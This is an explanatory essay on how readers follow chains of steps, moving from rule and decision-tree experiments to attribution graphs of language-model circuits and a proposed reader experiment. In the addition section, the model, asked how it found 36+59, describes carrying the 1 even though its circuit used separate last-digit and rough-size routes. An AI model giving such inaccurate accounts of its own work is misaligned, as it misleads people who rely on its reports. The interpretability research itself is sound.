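The table shows how many seconds each change added to the average response. The last row compares two ways of presenting the same concepts, either repeating the definition in each rule that used it or giving it a name on a separate line.

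| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Definitions repeated instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

Adding a concept slowed people more than adding a line in every case. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 9. This is probably because people could skip lines that didn't apply to their alien but couldn't skip concepts. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a fuller report on their experiments, Lage and colleagues explain that every concept was needed to reach the answer.

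The estimated burden of each extra line is less certain, since it was about three times as high in the earlier experiments. Lage and colleagues also write that the number of lines had a significant effect only in the food version, but their results table shows stronger evidence for an effect in the medical version.

The result in the last row surprised both teams, who had expected names to help. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled out "coughing or checking the news" each time than when they referred to "windy". This can still fit with the idea that segmentation makes reasoning easier, because the longer rule wasn't necessarily more complex in Halford's sense. A reader who sees "coughing" can ignore the rest of an either-or condition. Naming the concept simplified a step that was already manageable, but the reader then had to find another line and connect it. The names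 were also new to the participants, who used each one only briefly. A name that readers already know, or one that replaces a much longer definition, could still save time.

Accuracy again changed little. In the 2018 experiments, it fell slightly as the number of lines increased and, if anything, rose with the number of concepts. In the 2019 experiments, neither number had a significant effect on accuracy.

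This partly reflects how the researchers ran the experiments. They told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a question hard could take longer. They also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, which in 2019 was more than half of those recruited, and calculated response times only from correct answers. The figures in the table therefore show how an extra step affects people who can already do the task and who answer correctly, and provide little information about people who would have lost track of the steps.

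People made significantly more mistakes when judging the effect of a changed observation than when making a recommendation from the rules. In the experiments on length, these what-if questions also took 14 seconds longer when they were about food and 21 seconds longer when they were about medicine. Similarly, people using decision trees classified animals more accurately than they worked out what would change the classification.

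### Why time suffers more than accuracy

In both path-finding and decision trees, the reader's place on the page records most of their progress, which may explain why longer paths hurt performance so little. Someone four levels down a decision tree can forget the first three answers, because the node they have reached already reflects them. Someone counting links has to remember one number as well as their place. If they lose either, they can look back and start again, which takes time but needn't cause an error.

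In the pond diagram, by contrast, the reader's place in the diagram doesn't show the result so far. The same was true of the pulley diagrams, where people with low spatial scores made many more errors late in the chain. The alien rules fall in between, because a reader has to remember that "windy" applies but can quickly check that single fact again. So flat accuracy in a decision tree is weak evidence that people can follow a causal chain of the same length.

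Displays that make it easier to keep one's place can still help. *ReTrace* (2025) compared ways of presenting the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. People gave a median ease rating of 6 to a timeline of the steps and 4 to the raw text. They also found the work significantly less demanding with a second display, which arranged the steps as nodes, than with the raw text. Neither display made people significantly faster, perhaps because they spent time exploring the display before starting the task. The study compared displays, so it doesn't measure how each extra step of reasoning affects the reader.

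None of these experiments found a maximum number of hops. Ware's group tested up to five links and Piltaver's up to seven levels, and the rule experiments introduced at most five new concepts. The paths in Yoghourdjian's diagrams had up to seven links, but people's failures depended mostly on the network's size and density. Relational complexity theory sets no maximum for simple chains either.

Readers may run out of patience first. At about six seconds per concept, ten more concepts would add a minute to the time needed to check one explanation, if the time per concept stayed constant. That extrapolates far beyond results that stopped at five, and each concept could well take longer as readers have more to keep track of. Outside an experiment, where nobody is paying them to finish, readers may give up much sooner.

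## How many hops a language-model circuit asks a reader to join

The decision trees and written rules in those experiments had a fixed number of steps. The length of a path through an attribution graph depends on choices researchers make while building the graph, and on whether the reader follows the published summary or the graph it summarizes.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the information at each position. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label.

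Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a more interpretable stand-in for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs as closely as possible with only a few features active at once. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Replacing the original model's MLPs with the transcoder produces the replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts.

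A stand-in that matches the original model's output half the time isn't good enough to explain a particular output, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They add the stand-in's errors back in as extra nodes and fix attention to its values in the original model. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, though it may use a different mechanism.

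The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most likely next tokens. The strength of a link is the activity of its source multiplied by a weight that stays constant for the prompt. If a feature has an activity of 2 and its weight on another feature is 3, it adds 6 to the other feature's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues remove most of them. To decide what to keep, they ignore whether links are positive or negative, and scale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled links, and a node's influence is the total strength of all the paths from it to the output. They keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 per cent of the influence, and then prune the links between them in a similar way.

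Pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the links. For example, a pruned graph with 500 nodes and 20,000 links would have started with about 5,000 nodes and 10 million links. After pruning, each node would still have an average of 40 incoming links.

Researchers can prune more than this, but the graph becomes less complete. The table shows the graph for a prompt about the acronym of an invented security group, pruned to four sizes. Completeness is roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features account for.

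| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (the default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Shorter paths and smaller circuits

Path length depends on the choice of stand-in. Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer features with features that each contribute to only one layer. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 links with the cross-layer features and 3.7 with the single-layer ones.

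The difference arises largely because models often repeat the same information from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer graph had a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced them all to features in the first layer. A reader loses little from this, because a sensible reader would have treated the repeated features as one chunk anyway.

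But the shorter graph also left out interactions that appeared in the longer one, where the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features kept reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the short path is easier to read partly because it is less accurate.

Another approach is to look for smaller circuits in the model's own parts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery*, run a model on two similar prompts, such as one about a war that started in 1950 and one about a war that started in 1901. They gradually replace each part's activity on the first prompt with its activity on the second. If the answer to the first prompt hardly changes, the part isn't needed. They test whole layers and single neurons at the same time, and find circuits with fewer nodes than earlier methods, without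 losing performance on the task.

Working with nodes instead of links makes the search manageable, since two successive sets of neurons in the small model GPT-2 have 2.3 million links between them. The resulting circuit isn't necessarily easier to read. Haider and colleagues minimise the number of parts, but a circuit with few parts can still have a long path through it. Someone also has to work out what each neuron left in the circuit does.

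### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, to which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". Leaving out some shortcuts, their summary looks like this:

```
"Dallas"  ---> Dallas  ---> Texas ---------+

+---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
"capital" ---> capital ---> say a capital -+
```

The words in quotation marks are tokens and the rest are supernodes. "Say Austin" is a group of features that make "Austin" more likely as the next word. The two everyday steps, to Texas and then to Austin, are drawn as four links, and a reader makes three joins to integrate them.

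Much of the influence travels by shorter routes. The Texas and "say a capital" features also raise the output directly, and Dallas features have direct positive links to Austin features. This helps explain how an average path can have only two or three links when the main route in a summary has four. If each node on a four-link path supplies half of the next node's input, the strength of the path is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, so a direct link of 0.1 would outweigh it.

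Anyone predicting an intervention has to account for the shortcuts, because blocking the Texas step leaves another path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the steps in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it output words that weren't capitals, and replacing the Texas features with California ones made it output "Sacramento".

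Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, found the same intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B. Their published graph has 26 selected nodes, 19 of them grouped into five supernodes. The Texas supernode contains six features, in layers 4, 7, 14, 16, 19 and 20. If each feature feeds the next, a path through that supernode has five links that the summary doesn't show.

In the same model, Hanna and colleagues replaced Texas with California by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and the California features by 10. "Sacramento" became the most likely output, at 30 per cent, while "Austin" fell from 44 per cent to 9. Ameisen and colleagues also often had to push features below zero to change an output. So a reader who understands the diagram may still be wrong about what happens when someone only switches a node off.

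### Adding 36 and 59

A longer example from the same two Anthropic papers is the sum 36 + 59. Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the last digit of the answer and its rough size separately, then combines them. This drawing is simplified, and leaves out a third route of intermediate precision:

```
36 ---> ends in 6 --------------------+
                                      +---> 6 + 9 ---> sum ends in 5 ----+
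59 ---> ends in 9 ---> add a ..9 -----+                                  |

+---> sum ends in 95 ---> "95"
59 ---> about 59 ---> add about 57 ---+                                  |
                                      +---> 36 + 60 ---> sum about 92 ---+
36 ---> about 30 ---------------------+
```

The top route starts with features for the last digits. They activate features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table. These in turn activate features for a sum that ends in 5. On the lower route, features for rough sizes lead to a sum of about 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Each route has six links from the token "59" to the output.

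The table applies Halford's measure to the main steps of both circuits. These counts are inferred from the theory, since neither his group nor the Anthropic researchers measured how hard readers find the steps.

| Step | What the reader relates | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas to Texas | City, state | 2 |
| Texas and "say a capital" to "say Austin" | State, kind of answer, city | 3 |
| 6 and 9 to "sum ends in 5" | Two last digits, last digit of the sum | 3 |
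| Rough sizes to "sum about 92" | Two rough sizes, rough sum | 3 |
| Rough sum and last digit to 95 | Rough sum, last digit, answer | 3 |

By this count the addition circuit is no more complex than the Dallas one, although it has more hops and more places where routes meet. It does add a demand on memory, because a reader who follows the top route first has to remember "ends in 5" while working out "about 92", or look back for it.

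Prior knowledge also interferes with reading the diagram. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Many readers will expect to find the carried 1 in the diagram too. In the Dallas example, the problem is instead that anyone who knows American geography can describe the circuit correctly without reading it.

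Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model confidently answer 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became what it would have been for 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same pattern would predict. A reader of the diagram could reasonably predict which digit would change, but not its new value.

This graph also covers only one sum. In a joint write-up by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". Such a trace can show how a model computed one sum, but not directly how it adds in general.

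### Inputs that add up and inputs that interact

The links into a feature add up on a given prompt, so a reader can consider each input's effect separately until a threshold matters.

One of Lindsey and colleagues' medical examples has a node with many inputs. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. Asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggests visual disturbances. In the summary, five groups of features for these findings lead to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and these lead to features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy contributes most, followed by blood pressure.

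If all five findings interacted, this step would relate six variables, and almost no one could follow it. But their effects add, so a reader can take them one at a time, except near the threshold below which a feature is completely inactive. As an invented example, suppose pregnancy contributes 5, blood pressure 3 and the other three findings 1 each, and the threshold is 7.5.

| Findings removed | Total input | Activity of the feature |
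|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| Headache | 10 | 10 |
| Blood pressure | 8 | 8 |
| Headache and blood pressure | 7 | 0 |

Removing the headache lowers the feature's activity by 1 if the blood pressure is still there, and by 8 if it isn't. The effect of one input now depends on another, which is exactly what makes variables count together in Halford's theory. A reader who had the numbers could still do the sum step by step and compare the total with the threshold. A drawing with plain arrows doesn't allow that. (A real supernode has several features with different thresholds, so it would probably fade more gradually than this.)

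The way features add their inputs also affects the number of hops. A single feature that responds whenever two numbers add up to 5 must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Each number contributes a fixed amount to the feature's input, and each pair's total must exceed the threshold. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 are made of the same four contributions, so their combined input is just as large. At least one of them must therefore exceed the threshold too, and the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

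Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the features can't represent a sum in general without an intermediate step, such as the one for "6 + 9". This extra hop is a form of segmentation that divides a relation one node can't handle into pieces it can, so a circuit may be longer because its steps are simpler. The hop may also come partly from the method. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues point out that other researchers found evidence that models add using a kind of trigonometry, with numbers arranged along a helix, and that attribution graphs of addition don't seem to recover this structure.

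Attention is a bigger problem because it can change the links themselves. On the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is", features for "opposite" help turn "small" into "large". They seem to do this mainly by changing where the model attends. The graph holds attention fixed, so the method can't detect this connection, and Lindsey and colleagues draw it as a dotted line. The "opposite" features resemble S in the invented diagram, whose line ends on an arrow.

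By the test for effective complexity, the variables here interact. "Large" is the opposite of "small" and a synonym of "big", while "little" is a synonym of "small". Splitting these facts into pairs and rejoining them would allow the false statement that "large" is a synonym of "small", because each of its pairs occurs in a true statement. The relation is therefore ternary, and the reader has to consider the starting word, the operation and the answer together.

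When a model computes its answer mostly through attention, the graph can be very easy to follow and explain almost nothing. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because of features marking the correct option as one that followed a "B", but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Hanna and colleagues note that recent work has begun to include attention in the graphs, which should fill some of these gaps and probably make the graphs longer.

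A careful reader can draw a wrong conclusion from a plausible circuit, even one with ordinary links. When the model is asked what sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays, "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" features and the model declines. When it is asked about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model decline, although a reader of the diagram would expect that it could. Lindsey and colleagues think their diagram captures only part of the mechanism.

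### How long readers take

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though checking it takes longer. They write that their interactive display is fairly complex and takes some time to learn.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar figure of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. Its author's first manual attempt at the Dallas graph took several days.

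At the 1.39 seconds per link that Ware's group measured, following four links should take about six seconds. Almost all of the estimated one to two hours needed to produce a summary must therefore go on other work, such as deciding what each feature means, which features belong together and which routes matter. A reader of the finished summary skips most of this work. The estimates are therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to join the hops, and a summary with twice as many links wouldn't necessarily take twice as long to produce.

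The hop counts also apply only to prompts where the method works. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the published cases are the successes. Hop counts from those cases may therefore understate what a typical prompt requires. In one failure, a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so a reader could not trace a path back from the model's refusal.

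Experts make mistakes even with the easiest material. Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled several addition features from examples of text alone, before they checked the features against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. For instance, they took a "6 + 9" feature for one that represented a sum ending in 5, which merges two successive steps of the circuit. They expect such errors to be worse for features about refusing requests, which can't be checked against a complete set of cases.

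All of this comes from people describing their own work. Neither Anthropic paper tested how well other readers understood its diagrams. A researcher may be right to feel that the picture is clear after two hours, but that feeling doesn't show whether they could predict the result of a new intervention.

### An experiment on hops and interactions

An experiment could test readers directly by varying the length of the path and the complexity of one step separately. The first part would use invented diagrams with letters for labels, so that nobody could answer from general knowledge. The path from the first node to the output would have two, four or eight links, and one node on the path would have two, three or four inputs.

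In half of the diagrams those inputs would interact, with some blocking or releasing others. In the other half, each input would add its own amount regardless of the others. This comparison matters because a node with four interacting inputs also has more arrows than a node with two. If readers did badly with both interacting and additive inputs, the number of arrows would be the likelier cause. Irrelevant nodes elsewhere would keep the total size of the diagrams the same.

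Each question would describe an intervention, such as switching off the first node, and ask whether the output would rise, fall or stay the same. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The reader would see the question first, then the links one by one in order. Each link would disappear as the next arrived in one version and stay on the screen in the other, so the versions would differ only in whether the reader could look back.

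That makes 36 conditions: three lengths, three numbers of inputs, two kinds of node and two displays. If 200 people answered one question in each condition, the experiment would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent between two conditions, assuming the answers are independent. The analysis should include everyone who started, even people who did badly during practice, because the rule experiments excluded many of the readers most likely to lose track.

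Halford's theory predicts that accuracy will fall as more inputs interact, even when the whole diagram stays visible, and will fall much less when the inputs simply add up. Extra links should mostly slow readers down when they can look back. When they can't, errors should increase with the length of the chain, as they did for people with low spatial scores in the pulley experiments. If accuracy fell just as steeply with chain length when everything was visible, distinguishing hops from interacting variables would be much less useful for designing diagrams than the theory suggests.

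Some participants should explain their reasoning aloud, to show whether they considered the inputs together or found a way to handle them in steps. Otherwise, a good score with four interacting inputs could be explained either way, and the researchers could choose the explanation they preferred.

The second part would use real circuits. Some participants would see the summary diagram and others only the prompt and the intervention, because many people could guess without the diagram that replacing Texas with California leads to Sacramento. The sum would be a better test. Participants would be asked which digit of 95 changes when researchers suppress "ends in 6". Someone who had understood the two routes should choose the last digit, while someone imagining the school method might expect the tens digit to change too.

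Researchers would have to score these answers twice, once against the diagram and once against what the model did. On the Michael Jordan prompt, a reader who predicted that the "unknown name" features would make the model decline to answer would have read the diagram correctly but been wrong about what the model did.
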